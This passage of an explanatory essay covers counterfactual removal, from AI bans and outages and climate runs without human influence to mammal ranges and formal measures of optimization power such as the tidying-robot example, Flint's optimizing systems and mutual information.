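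The size of the shortfall here also depends on the baseline. White-collar employment was about 700,000 below its April 2023 level and 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023. Neither comparison removes AI alone. An economy that had followed its pre-pandemic trend, for example, would also have had no pandemic and none of the interest rate changes that followed.

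The contrast with the rest of the economy is better evidence, because a general slump would probably have reduced hiring there too. But it cannot give the national effect of AI, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's study of railroads explains why. They found that counties whose market access grew by one standard deviation more had 20% higher productivity. They could not add up these differences to get a national total, because some of the gain came from workers and materials that moved from other counties. Similarly, if a graduate who cannot find office work becomes an electrician, the difference between the two kinds of employment grows by two jobs, but total employment stays the same.

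### Bans and outages

Sometimes a government or a technical fault does take an AI system away. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Other European countries kept access, so researchers could compare how outcomes changed in Italy with how they changed elsewhere. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that outcomes in both places would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

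The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study programmers. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that disguise a user's location, which would have let them reach ChatGPT despite the ban.

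Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and suggests that the ban's effect was more complicated and depended on experience. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed companies. Share prices depend on what investors expect over many years, so the 9% reflects their guesses about how long the ban would last and what regulators might do next, as well as any work that companies lost in April.

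The ban was also a leaky removal. Suppose that only 40% of Italian users stopped using ChatGPT, and that average output fell by 2%. If the ban affected nobody else, output among those who stopped fell by 5%. But a programmer who spent a morning finding a way around the block also lost working time, and that loss is an effect of the ban, not of being without AI. This fat-hand side effect could account for some of the drop in the first two days.

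Outages are harder to avoid and usually come without warning, which makes them useful for measuring immediate effects. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. It does not show how much those investors would have traded if ChatGPT had never existed, since they might have subscribed to a different service or hired an analyst.

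During an outage, people also keep what they have learned from the system. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14%. During outages, workers who had been using the assistant still handled conversations faster than they had before they got it. Comparing their work just before and during an outage would therefore miss part of the assistant's effect.

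In other cases an outage exaggerates the effect, because people have given up their alternatives. An office might write 12 reports a week with AI. If AI had never existed, it would have employed another analyst and written 10. During a week-long outage it has neither the AI nor the analyst, so it writes 6. Comparing the outage with a normal week would suggest that AI adds 6 reports a week, although it adds only 2 compared with a world that never had AI. If the staff catch up by writing 18 reports the following week, a researcher who looks at the two weeks together will find no effect.

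A national rail strike in 1890 would have raised the same problem. In Fogel's hypothetical America without railroads, people could ship their wheat by canal, but a merchant during a strike would have found some canals abandoned and too few boats on the others. His losses that week could have been far greater than Fogel's estimate, even if that estimate was exactly right for a country that had never had railroads.

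## Removing humanity from the Earth

When Fogel asked what Americans would have done without railroads, he could look up the 1890 rates for boats and wagons. Nobody has records of a recent Earth without people, but scientists have produced useful figures by removing something narrower than humanity, such as its emissions, its farms, or its effects on where mammals live.

### Climate models with human influences held at 1850

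To estimate how much people have warmed the planet, climate scientists run the same computer models with different inputs. In one set of runs, all the main influences on the climate follow their actual history. In another, called hist-nat, only the sun's output and volcanic particles follow their actual history. *The Detection and Attribution Model Intercomparison Project (DAMIP v2.0) contribution to CMIP7* (Gillett, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) says that the hist-nat runs correspond to a world "in which human influence is removed".

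CMIP's *Experiment Setup and Forcings Guidance*, from the project that coordinates these runs, lists the inputs modellers should hold constant, including greenhouse gases, industrial emissions, land use and population density. Two guides to the input data, input4MIPs' *Land use* and *Population density*, recommend 1850 values for those two inputs. The "natural" world in these runs therefore still has the fields, pastures and cities of 1850 and more than a billion people. Some models use population density to calculate how many fires people start or put out. Emissions from burning vegetation also stay constant, because Gillett and colleagues could not easily separate human causes of fires from natural ones.

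These runs remove influences on the climate rather than people themselves. Every input has a stated value, so any modelling group can carry out the same intervention. But the runs can't show how much forest an Earth without humans would have, because they include the farmland that existed in 1850.

Models differ in how strongly they respond to greenhouse gases, so researchers adjust the simulated responses to fit observed temperatures. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) combine three attribution methods, two of which use CMIP simulations. They estimate that human activity had warmed the Earth by 1.37 °C in 2025 compared with 1850–1900, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C. The observed warming was 1.39 °C, so natural causes contributed almost nothing on balance.

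The figure of 1.37 °C is a net effect. Greenhouse gases alone would have caused more than 1.6 °C of warming, but other human influences, mainly particles that reflect sunlight, partly offset it. The figure also leaves out any warming that people caused before the baseline period.

Researchers also have to decide which changes count as human. Forests grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, and governments count some of this extra growth as a human removal of carbon if it happens on managed land. Forster and colleagues treat it as natural in their main estimate. Global emissions in 2023 were equivalent to 45.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide according to national inventories and 56.3 billion according to Forster and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from how they classify the extra growth, and measuring the trees more accurately would not remove that part.

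Modellers face a similar choice with carbon dioxide. They can set its concentration directly, as in the standard version, or have the model calculate it from emissions and from what the land and oceans absorb or release. Gillett and colleagues describe a natural-only run of the second kind as a possible "true counterfactual", but they recommend the standard version for explaining changes in the physical climate, because scientists have accurate measurements of past carbon dioxide.

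### Where mammals would live

Faurby and Svenning (2015), in *Historic and prehistoric human-driven extinctions have reshaped global mammal diversity patterns*, tried to remove much more of human history by mapping where 5,747 mammal species would live today if people had never influenced them. They started from published maps of current ranges and checked the species that people were most likely to have affected, such as threatened species, large species and those in isolated places like Madagascar. They changed the ranges of 1,085 species. They also included 260 species that died out between 130,000 years ago and the year 1500.

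They divided the world into squares about 110 kilometres across and counted each species once in every square within its range. For land mammals heavier than 44.5 kilograms, the count rose from 67,306 on the current maps to 242,960 on the maps without human influence. For all non-marine mammals it rose by only 21%, because the animals people have eliminated were mostly large.

Today, sub-Saharan Africa has the greatest variety of large mammals. On Faurby and Svenning's maps of a world without human influence, its large mammals are about as varied as those of other continents, and the areas with the most species are in the southern Rocky Mountains, Mexico and northern Argentina. This suggests that Africa stands out because it kept more of its large animals. Areas with a wide range of elevations also have more large species today, but this relationship is not statistically significant on the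 maps without human influence. It may exist today because steep ground protected some animals from hunters.

The maps remove human effects on ranges but keep roughly the present climate, although a world without people would have been cooler. Faurby and Svenning considered natural barriers and other species when estimating ranges, but they did not simulate how all the restored animals would affect one another. Yodzis's food webs suggest that these interactions could matter. If mammoths, horses and giant ground sloths all returned to the same grassland, some might do worse than their separately estimated ranges suggest.

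A more serious criticism is that, by restoring all 260 species, Faurby and Svenning assumed that people, not the climate, caused every global and continental extinction in the period. They acknowledge that this is probably wrong for a few species, including a giant Caribbean rodent that may have died out before people arrived. They did allow for climate in regional losses. For example, they did not return musk oxen to southern Europe, which became too warm for them after the last ice age.

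The results in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) support a large role for people in past extinctions, although the paper calls the extent of that role contentious. Human population size predicted past extinctions with 96% accuracy, while past climate did no better than chance. However, Mathew Stewart and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* (2021) that declines of large mammals in North America followed changes in climate, not human population growth. If they are right, some of the animals on the American maps would have disappeared from the continent even if people had never reached it.

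The result also depends on which humans we remove. Africa lost many large mammals more than a million years ago, and early relatives of our species may have contributed. Faurby and Svenning do not restore those animals, so removing every member of the human genus, rather than only the people of the last 130,000 years, might make Africa's losses look much larger.

### Plant growth without farms

Ecologists also measure how much of the world's plant growth people take or prevent. Net primary production is the material that plants add in a year after using some of their energy to stay alive. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* defines human appropriation of it as:

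human appropriation = potential growth − growth left in ecosystems after harvest

Potential growth is what plants would produce in the current climate if people did not use the land. Suppose a hectare of forest would produce 10 tonnes a year. A farmer replaces it with wheat that produces 8 tonnes, and she harvests 5, leaving 3. Human appropriation is the 2 tonnes that no longer grow plus the 5 she harvests, a total of 7 tonnes, or 70% of potential growth.

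This method removes farming and logging but keeps the warmer climate and the extra carbon dioxide, which makes plants grow faster. The climate runs instead remove modern emissions but keep the farmland of 1850. Neither comparison world is an Earth without humans, and adding their results together would not describe one.

Krausmann (2013) estimated that human appropriation rose from 13% of potential growth in 1910 to 25% in 2005, while the population quadrupled. Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* gives a current figure of 30%. Some of the apparent increase since 2005 may come from a different baseline. Stenzel, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *biospheremetrics v1.0.2*, divide by potential growth in 1550–1579, whereas earlier studies divided by potential growth in the year they were measuring. If the hectare of forest had a potential growth of only 9 tonnes in 1550, the farmer's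 7 tonnes would be 78% instead of 70%.

Irrigation can make human appropriation negative. Suppose a hectare of desert would produce 2 tonnes a year, but a farmer waters it, grows 6 and harvests 3. That leaves 3 tonnes, 1 more than the desert would have produced, so appropriation is −1 tonne. Adding this to the wheat farmer's 7 gives 6, as if changing the desert had undone some of the change to the forest. Stenzel and colleagues mostly ignore the minus signs when adding up areas, which would give 8 here. The total of 6 measures the net loss of plant growth, while 8 is closer to how much people have altered it.

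A global total also doesn't show where the changes are. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) mapped human appropriation together with a measure of ecological disruption for every year since 1600. It found that 60% of the world's land had passed a local safe limit and 38% was already at high risk of degradation.

### If there had never been farmers

The climate runs treat 1850 as a time before people had much effect on the climate. The climate scientist William Ruddiman (2003) disputed this, proposing that farmers began to raise greenhouse gas concentrations thousands of years ago by clearing forests, flooding rice fields and keeping livestock.

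Ruddiman's main evidence comes from air trapped in Antarctic ice. In earlier warm periods between ice ages, carbon dioxide peaked and then declined. In the current one, it began to decline but then rose again. RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, compares the current period with one about 780,000 years ago. Carbon dioxide peaked at about 270 parts per million in both. In the earlier period, it had fallen to 245–250 by the equivalent of the present day, but in ours it had risen to 280–285 before industry began. Ruddiman had proposed a natural level of 240–245.

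If he is right, the world of 1850 was already warmer than it would have been without farmers. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C. On that estimate, going from 240 to 280 parts per million eventually adds 3 × log₂(280/240), or about 0.7 °C. This is about half of the 1.37 °C that Forster and colleagues attribute to people since the late nineteenth century.

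The most common objection is that there were too few farmers to cause the difference in carbon dioxide. Ruddiman (2007), in *The early anthropogenic hypothesis*, accepted that carbon from early deforestation could explain only about a quarter of it. He attributed the rest to feedbacks, including an ocean that stayed warmer because of human activity. If farmers set off those feedbacks, the whole difference is still an effect of farming, but the argument depends on how the ocean responded as well as on how much forest people cleared.

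A later reconstruction by Jed Kaplan supports a larger direct contribution. In it, early farmers released about 340 billion tonnes of carbon, enough to raise carbon dioxide by about 24 parts per million, according to RealClimate. But most of those emissions came too late to explain the start of the rise, and other scientists attribute much of the rise to slow natural changes in ocean chemistry after the ice age. The evidence that farming raised methane is stronger. Eos' *Early Agriculture Has Kept Earth Warm for Millennia* describes a review that found rice irrigation was probably responsible for much of the methane increase between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago.

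Even this hypothesis does not remove humanity. It removes farmers and leaves the hunters who may have killed the mammoths.

### If everyone vanished tonight

If people vanished tonight, their machines would remain. Alan Weisman's book *The World Without Us* (2007) describes the New York subway, where pumps remove about 50 million litres of water on an ordinary day. Without electricity and people to maintain the pumps, many of the tunnels would flood within days. About a quarter of the Netherlands is below sea level, and much of that land would slowly flood too. Dams might last for decades or fail in the first big flood, depending partly on how their operators had left the gates.

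"Everyone vanishes tonight" is therefore still ambiguous. With a day's warning, people could shut down nuclear reactors, open dam gates and let cattle out of their barns. The planet would have no people either way, but the rivers and animals could be in very different states a year later.

The climate would not return to its earlier state either. Most of the particles that reflect sunlight would leave the lower atmosphere within weeks, while much of the carbon dioxide would remain for centuries, so the Earth could warm slightly at first. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018) that if all human emissions stopped at once, further warming over the next two or three decades would probably be less than half a degree.

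| State of the Earth next year | Humans never evolved | Humans vanish tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Perhaps 240–280 parts per million | About 425 parts per million |
| Temperature | Roughly 1.4–2 °C cooler than now | About the same as now, or slightly warmer |
| Mammoths in North America | Probably still there | Still extinct |
| Low-lying parts of the Netherlands | Marsh, peat and lagoons | Farmland and towns, starting to flood |

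The land around the Chernobyl nuclear plant suggests what happens to wildlife when people leave suddenly. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986. Tatiana Deryabina and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* (2015) that elk, deer and wild boar had become about as common there as in nature reserves in the region, and wolves more than seven times as common. This removal was fat-handed, because the accident also spread radiation, which may have harmed the animals. It was also local, so wolves could move in from elsewhere. If people disappeared everywhere, animals could recolonize a place only if they still survived somewhere else.

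### The drop in human movement in 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments told billions of people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. Christian Rutz and colleagues called the resulting drop in human movement the "anthropause". It removed many people from roads, parks and beaches but left the roads, buildings and farmland in place. It was also too short to affect anything that builds up over years. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5% in 2020, for example, but the amount in the air still rose.

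Marlee Tucker and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) used GPS trackers to compare the movements of 2,300 land mammals from 43 species during the lockdowns with their movements in the same period of 2019. On average, neither their movements nor their avoidance of roads changed. But where lockdowns were strict, the animals' longer ten-day journeys increased in length by 73%, and in areas heavily modified by people, animals were 36% closer to roads. Averaging over all the lockdowns hid these changes, partly because lockdowns differed between countries.

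In a 2024 paper in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, Cole Burton and colleagues used automatic cameras to study 163 mammal species in 102 projects. In undeveloped areas, mammals were less active when more people were around. In developed areas they were more active, though more of their activity was at night. One possible reason for the increase is that species unable to tolerate people had already disappeared from developed areas, while food attracted some of those that remained. Keeping people indoors for a few months would not bring back the missing species, so it cannot show how much wildlife those areas would have had if nobody had built there.

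Tourists normally visit the Swedish island of Stora Karlsö to see its guillemots, and the tourists' absence in 2020 harmed the birds. Jonas Hentati-Sundberg and colleagues reported in *Biological Conservation* (2021) that white-tailed eagles were present about seven times as much as usual that year and frightened guillemots off their nesting ledges. The guillemots' breeding success was 26% below its long-term average. Tourists had evidently been protecting the colony by keeping eagles away. But people had also once made those eagles rare in the Baltic through hunting and pollution. If there had never been any people, the guillemots would have lived with eagles all along and might have nested somewhere else.

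## What happens to optimization measures when removal is ill-defined

Tourists on Stora Karlsö unintentionally protected the island's guillemots. Measuring that kind of influence requires only a comparison world. Measuring optimization power also requires a goal, because it depends on how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been without the optimizer. If "without the optimizer" describes several worlds, the optimizer has a score for each, and those scores can differ enormously.

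### Several scores for one robot

The tidying robot's score of 11 bits, from a default probability of 1/2048, assumes that nobody else would tidy. In one invented extension of the example, the owner is at home when the robot is removed, and tidies with probability 1/2, so the robot's success scores only 1 bit. In another, the shop sends a replacement robot that succeeds 99 times in 100, so the score is −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits.

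Suppose the builder gives equal weight to the case where nobody would tidy and the case where the owner might. If she averages the probabilities, she gets a default of about 1/4 and a score of about 2 bits. If she averages the scores, she gets 6 bits, which corresponds to a default probability of 1/64. Both methods look reasonable, but their estimates of how likely the room was to be tidy anyway differ by a factor of 16.

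The disagreement arises because the score is logarithmic, so it depends on the ratio between probabilities. Adding 0.001 to a default probability of 1/2 lowers the score by about 0.003 bits. Adding 0.001 to a default probability of 1/2048 roughly triples that probability and lowers the score by 1.6 bits. Measuring a high score accurately therefore requires a precise estimate of how often a very rare outcome would happen in a world that nobody has observed.

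Averaging the default probabilities gives the most influence to worlds where the outcome is likely anyway. If there is a 1% chance that a neighbour was certain to come and tidy the room, the average default probability is at least 0.01, so the score cannot exceed about 6.6 bits, however unlikely a tidy room is in the other worlds. If the scores are averaged instead, worlds where the outcome is nearly impossible have the most influence. A 1% weight on a world with a default probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ adds 10 bits to the average, and any weight on a world where the probability is zero makes the average infinite.

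The right average depends on why the builder has two cases. If she does not know whether the owner was at home that day, the averaged probability is what she believes about the room, so the score is 2 bits. The other average, 6 bits, is the score she can expect to give after she finds out where the owner was. But if "without the robot" leaves open whether the owner is there, she has nothing to find out. Neither average describes either world, and she would do better to report both scores, 11 bits and 1 bit.

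A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two measures that avoid the logarithm. One is the improvement over the default average in standard deviations, and the other is that improvement as a share of the largest possible. The table applies them to a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, where a tidy room counts as 1 and an untidy room as 0.

| Without the robot | Average score in bits | Standard deviations | Share of possible improvement |
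|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tidies | 9.9 | 41 | 0.90 |
| The owner tidies half the time | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| A replacement succeeds 99% of the time | 0.01 | −0.9 | −9 |

The share of possible improvement barely changes if the owner might have tidied, so it is a better choice for someone unsure about what the owner would have done. It fails badly when a replacement is available, because the replacement leaves only 0.01 to gain and the original robot scores 0.09 below the replacement. Changing the formula can make a score less sensitive to one kind of doubt about the comparison world, but the builder still has to specify that world.

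### Whether the score describes the robot or the observer

The same discussion contains a long dispute about where the default distribution comes from. Garrett Baker distrusted any measure based on how surprising an outcome is. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm knows where it will end up, so its success does not surprise her. By such a measure, the algorithm would seem not to be an optimizer to her, and nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

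Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote the post, introduced the tidying robot to answer this. The 11 bits come from the builder's beliefs about the room without the robot, not from doubt about the robot. MacDermott also pointed out that the baseline is fixed, so learning more about the actual world can increase the distance from the baseline as easily as reduce it. Running the experiment with identical messy rooms avoids the need to talk about imaginary worlds.

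This is a good answer for the robot, because the experiment would correct the builder if her beliefs were wrong. We have no such check on beliefs about an Earth without people.

Another participant argued that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person who gets one in the desert should score higher. To calculate how much higher, we need to know how likely a taco was in each place by default. But that is close to asking how difficult the task was, which is what we wanted to measure.

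The measure still needs a default distribution, as a further comment showed with a deliberately silly ranking of outcomes. The ranking puts "the laws of physics continue to hold" above a vast number of outcomes in which they break in different ways. If we count all these outcomes equally, everything that happens scores as extremely strong optimization. A default that makes the laws of physics almost certain to hold brings the score down to zero, as it should. Counting outcomes equally is also a choice of default, because it assumes a uniform distribution.

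### Drawing a line around the optimizer

Yudkowsky's example of recognising intelligence is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To score the friend, he might compare the actual journey with one that takes random turns. *Meaning and Agency* (2023), by the AI researcher Abram Demski, points out that Yudkowsky's beliefs do not supply this comparison. Whichever way the car turns, he expects to reach the airport, because he believes the driver knows the way. To make the comparison, he has to forget the driver's competence while keeping everything else he knows about the city.

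Demski suspects that any general procedure for selectively forgetting an agent would need an "agency detector", because the agent must be identified before it can be forgotten. The researcher Alex Altair replied that people do this all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, Altair imagines what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that this often works but doubted that it has a satisfying mathematical form. Imagining a typical person also replaces the friend with someone else, so it doesn't show what would happen if the friend were simply absent.

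Demski's alternative does not require removing anyone, because it uses Alice's ordinary beliefs as the baseline. Alice regards Bob as pursuing a goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice to pursue that goal herself. A passenger who wanted to reach the airport would copy the driver's turns, so the driver counts as pursuing that goal. But a chess champion would not copy a beginner's moves, even though the beginner is also trying to win. Demski suggests that Alice can recognise weaker agents by judging them from a less informed point of view, but this again requires choosing a baseline.

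Some optimizers have an obvious baseline. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski distinguishes a selection process, which can try many options and keep the best, from a control process, which gets only one attempt. A program that tests 1,024 bridge designs and picks the strongest has achieved 10 bits of optimization relative to a random choice from its list, and we can calculate this without imagining the world with the program removed. A heat-seeking missile takes only one path, so we can judge how small its target is only by comparing it with the places the missile might have hit instead, which depend on what we assume would have steered it.

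The tidying robot is a controller in this sense, and so is humanity. Many controllers contain a selection process, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. Scoring the robot by its internal search would avoid the counterfactual, but it would measure how well the robot chooses among the plans it considers, not how much it changes the room. A robot that picks the best of 1,024 plans according to its map gets 10 bits even if the map is wrong and it tidies a cupboard instead of the room.

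An older objection to Yudkowsky's measure is that the observer chooses both the boundary around the optimizer and the theory used to predict what would happen without it. One reply is that some theories are plainly better than others, as Newton's mechanics is better than Aristotle's. Experiments can show this, but they cannot show where the boundary should go.

Where we draw the system's boundary can affect its score more than which theory we use. Suppose the robot succeeds nine times in ten, the owner tidies half the time if there is no robot, and the room has a 1/2048 chance of being tidy with neither of them. One evening the room is tidy. Removing the robot alone gives a score of 1 bit, and removing the owner alone gives −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Removing the whole household gives 11 bits, far more than the sum of the separate scores, because the robot and the owner can each partly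 stand in for the other.

### When a clear removal gives the wrong answer

By some definitions, a system optimizes for whatever would be much scarcer if the system were absent or behaved at random. The AI researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). Without its cap, a bottle would probably lose its water, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Without a liver, Filan would be unable to earn money, but the liver is not trying to increase anyone's bank balance. In both cases the removal is clear enough and makes a difference, but that difference is not evidence that the part removed is an optimizer.

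Filan later described the opposite error in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024). A competent Go player is trying to win a game. Unknown to the player, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they vanish or start to play badly. Removing the player therefore makes that side more likely to win, even though the player is not trying to lose.

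In an invented example where Shin would win 95% of the time, a win scores 0.07 bits for the player. If the player's side would instead forfeit the game, the default probability of winning is zero and the score is infinite, even though the player's moves are the same in both cases.

A respondent to Filan questions whether the player is optimizing for that side to win. A player who wanted only that should get up and let Shin play, so perhaps the goal is to win without help. The respondent acknowledges that this works less well for a player who doesn't know Shin is there, and proposes judging the player by the player's own beliefs. Those beliefs would not include Shin, so the player would get a sensible score, but someone would first have to work out what the player believes. If the same method were applied to humanity, it would be hard to say whose beliefs to use.

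Filan hoped for a definition that referred to a system's internal workings, so that someone could inspect an algorithm and tell whether it was optimizing without having to run it.

### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (2020), by Alex Flint, does not use a comparison world. It treats the optimizer and the things it acts on as a single system and considers how that system responds to disturbance. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way.

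Flint begins with a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps can correct the change and still arrive at 1.414, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer. The program recovers only from some changes, although Flint describes it as recovering from any number. Changing the guess to −1 leads it to −1.414, and with Flint's step size, changing it to 30 makes each guess larger than the last until the program fails. The basin of guesses that lead to 1.414 therefore has edges, which have to be found.

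A team of builders with materials, food and a plan also counts. If someone pulls down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it in the morning. Billiard balls do not count, because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not count either, because the cap keeps the water in but nothing brings back a drop that gets out.

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it, but a low fence would stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the fence. The robot also adds weak points, since changing a single bit in its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

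In a system like this, the robot is clearly the engine and the ball is the object. A tree grows toward its full size and may send up a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base, but it has no such division. Flint considers whether the DNA might be the engine and rejects the idea, because every cell has its own copy, so damaging a few changes little, and because DNA can do nothing without the rest of the tree. Flint answers Filan's question about the liver in the same way. A person earning a living in an economy is an optimizing system, but asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

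For the tidying robot, this replaces three scores with one test. Someone scatters clothes on the floor and checks whether the room is tidy again by evening. The household passes if the robot, the owner or a replacement picks them up, so nobody has to decide what would have happened without the robot.

The drawback is that the test doesn't show who was responsible. A household could pass whether the robot does the work or the robot is broken and the owner does it. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the Go player correctly, at least against a weak opponent, because the player keeps steering the game back toward a win. But if the system includes Shin, it would also tend toward a win with the player asleep. To give the player any credit, we have to leave Shin out of the system, which means drawing a boundary again.

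Whether something counts as an optimizing system also depends on how we choose the target and the system's boundary. Flint says a satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it does not return to the old one. But air drag gradually lowers a satellite in low orbit, so if the target is "wreckage on the ground", the satellite will reach it from a wide range of orbits and after a wide range of pushes. A satellite with thrusters can hold its orbit, but this counts as optimization only if we treat the thrusters as part of the system rather than as an outside disturbance.

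A reviewer whose critique was posted with the essay notes that mathematicians already study such systems as attractors, which Flint acknowledges. The reviewer argues that the definition omits learning, which lets an agent steer toward its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a learning requirement, the reviewer says, a spreading infection and runaway global warming also count as optimizing systems. The reviewer also objects to dividing states into targets and everything else, since most goals can be met to different degrees.

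A bigger limitation for measuring humanity's influence is that much of it has no target. Flint's definition describes well how people rebuilt San Francisco after the earthquake and fire of 1906 destroyed most of it. But people did not steer the atmosphere toward 425 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and they would not have restored that level if a volcano had changed it. Estimating how much of that carbon dioxide is due to people still requires a comparison world.

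### Comparing a trajectory with the average

Altair combines Yudkowsky's measurement of optimization in bits with Flint's attention to whole systems. In the discussion of *Meaning and Agency*, Altair proposes comparing what a system does with the average over every course it could have taken. Altair first attributed this idea to Flint, but accepted Demski's correction that Flint makes no such comparison. The average includes the course with the optimizer in it, but that course hardly affects the average if few courses lead to outcomes as good.

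Altair's version starts by giving each state a score in bits, as Yudkowsky does. A system that moves from a 2-bit state to a 9-bit state has gained 7 bits. Altair then defines:

counterfactual optimization = bits gained from the actual starting state − average bits gained from all the starting states under consideration

The subtraction is there because some systems improve without anything we would call an optimizer. If every course gained 7 bits in the same time, the actual course would score zero.

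We don't have to remove the robot here, because the starting states already include some with no working robot. But the result depends on which starting states we include. Suppose a room has 1,024 equally weighted arrangements, ranked from messiest to tidiest, and a working robot always produces the tidiest. Starting from the messiest, the room gains 10 bits. The average gain over every possible mess, always with a working robot, is about 8.6 bits, so the robot's work counts for only the difference, 1.4 bits. If only one starting state in a thousand contains a working robot and the room otherwise stays as it is, the average gain is less than 0.01 bits, and the same work counts for almost 10.

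The set of starting states therefore serves as the default distribution. Including every physically possible state would avoid having to choose among them, but Flint notes that nearly all arrangements of the atoms in a patch of woodland are a uniform hazy gas. Averaging over all arrangements of the Earth's atoms would compare humanity with a ball of gas rather than with an Earth that has forests and elephants but no people, and moss would score almost as high as a civilization.

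### Searching for the optimizer

Altair also suggests a way to locate an optimizer, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, known as glider guns, keep producing gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. A researcher could rank states by the number of gliders, flip one cell, run the game for 1,000 steps and count the gliders again. After she had done this for every cell, the optimizer would be located in the cells whose flipping greatly reduced the count. Altair expected most flips either to make no difference or to stop the gliders almost completely, but had not run the calculation.

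Some disturbances would ruin the result even though they start outside the optimizer. Changing several cells in an empty corner might create a shape that travels across the grid and destroys the gun. Altair compares this to an asteroid and does not want to count the empty corner as part of the gun. Disturbing one cell at a time should avoid most such cases.

But disturbing one small region at a time can also miss an optimizer entirely. Altair's example is the biosphere. If someone destroyed all life in any one square mile of the Earth's surface, plants and animals from the surrounding area would eventually fill it again. A researcher who cleared each square mile in turn, waited for it to recover and measured the total amount of life would conclude that none of them mattered. Her measured effects would add up to zero across all of the Earth's roughly 197 million square miles, although clearing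 them all at once would end life on the planet. She would notice more if she counted species, because some live in only one valley.

The robot and its owner are a small example of this, since removing either had far less effect than removing both. Much human activity is similarly spread across people who can substitute for one another. If one bakery closes, its customers buy their bread elsewhere, so a researcher who closed bakeries one at a time might conclude that bakers contribute very little to the bread supply.

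Disturbing several regions together would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A map divided into 1,000 regions has 499,500 pairs of regions and more than 166 million groups of three. Larger disturbances are also more likely to do damage unrelated to the optimizer, like the shape that smashes the glider gun.

A region can also be fragile for uninteresting reasons. Cutting off the electricity stops the tidying robot, so the search might locate part of the optimizer in a power station fifty miles away, just as it might locate part of Filan's earning ability in his liver. The search depends, too, on a clear definition of disturbing a region. A cell in the Game of Life has only two states, so there is only one way to change it, but disturbing a square mile of farmland could mean flooding it, poisoning the soil or moving the farmers to a town.

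## Cutting the flow of information instead of removing the system

A researcher could also disturb a square mile of farmland by changing only what the farmers know, for example by sending each of them the weather forecast for a different valley. If the harvest shrinks, the correct forecasts had been helping. This is scrambling, which destroys correlations between a system and its surroundings while leaving both in place. It avoids the question of what would have grown on the land if nobody had farmed it, but it can only detect influence that depends on information.

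### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose a household leaves its dirty laundry in one of four rooms, each equally often. Someone who doesn't know which room it is needs two yes-or-no questions to find out, so the location has an entropy of 2 bits. In general, the entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum covers all possible values. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and low when one value is nearly certain. If a room is tidy 99% of the time, its state has an entropy of only 0.08 bits.

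Mutual information measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Writing H(X, Y) for the entropy of the pair, it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

If the tidying robot always remembers the right room, its memory and the location each have 2 bits of entropy. The pair also has 2 bits, because either one determines the other, so the mutual information is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. If the robot remembers only which floor the laundry is on, and each floor has two of the rooms, the mutual information is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 bit. If the memory is independent of the laundry's location, the mutual information is zero.

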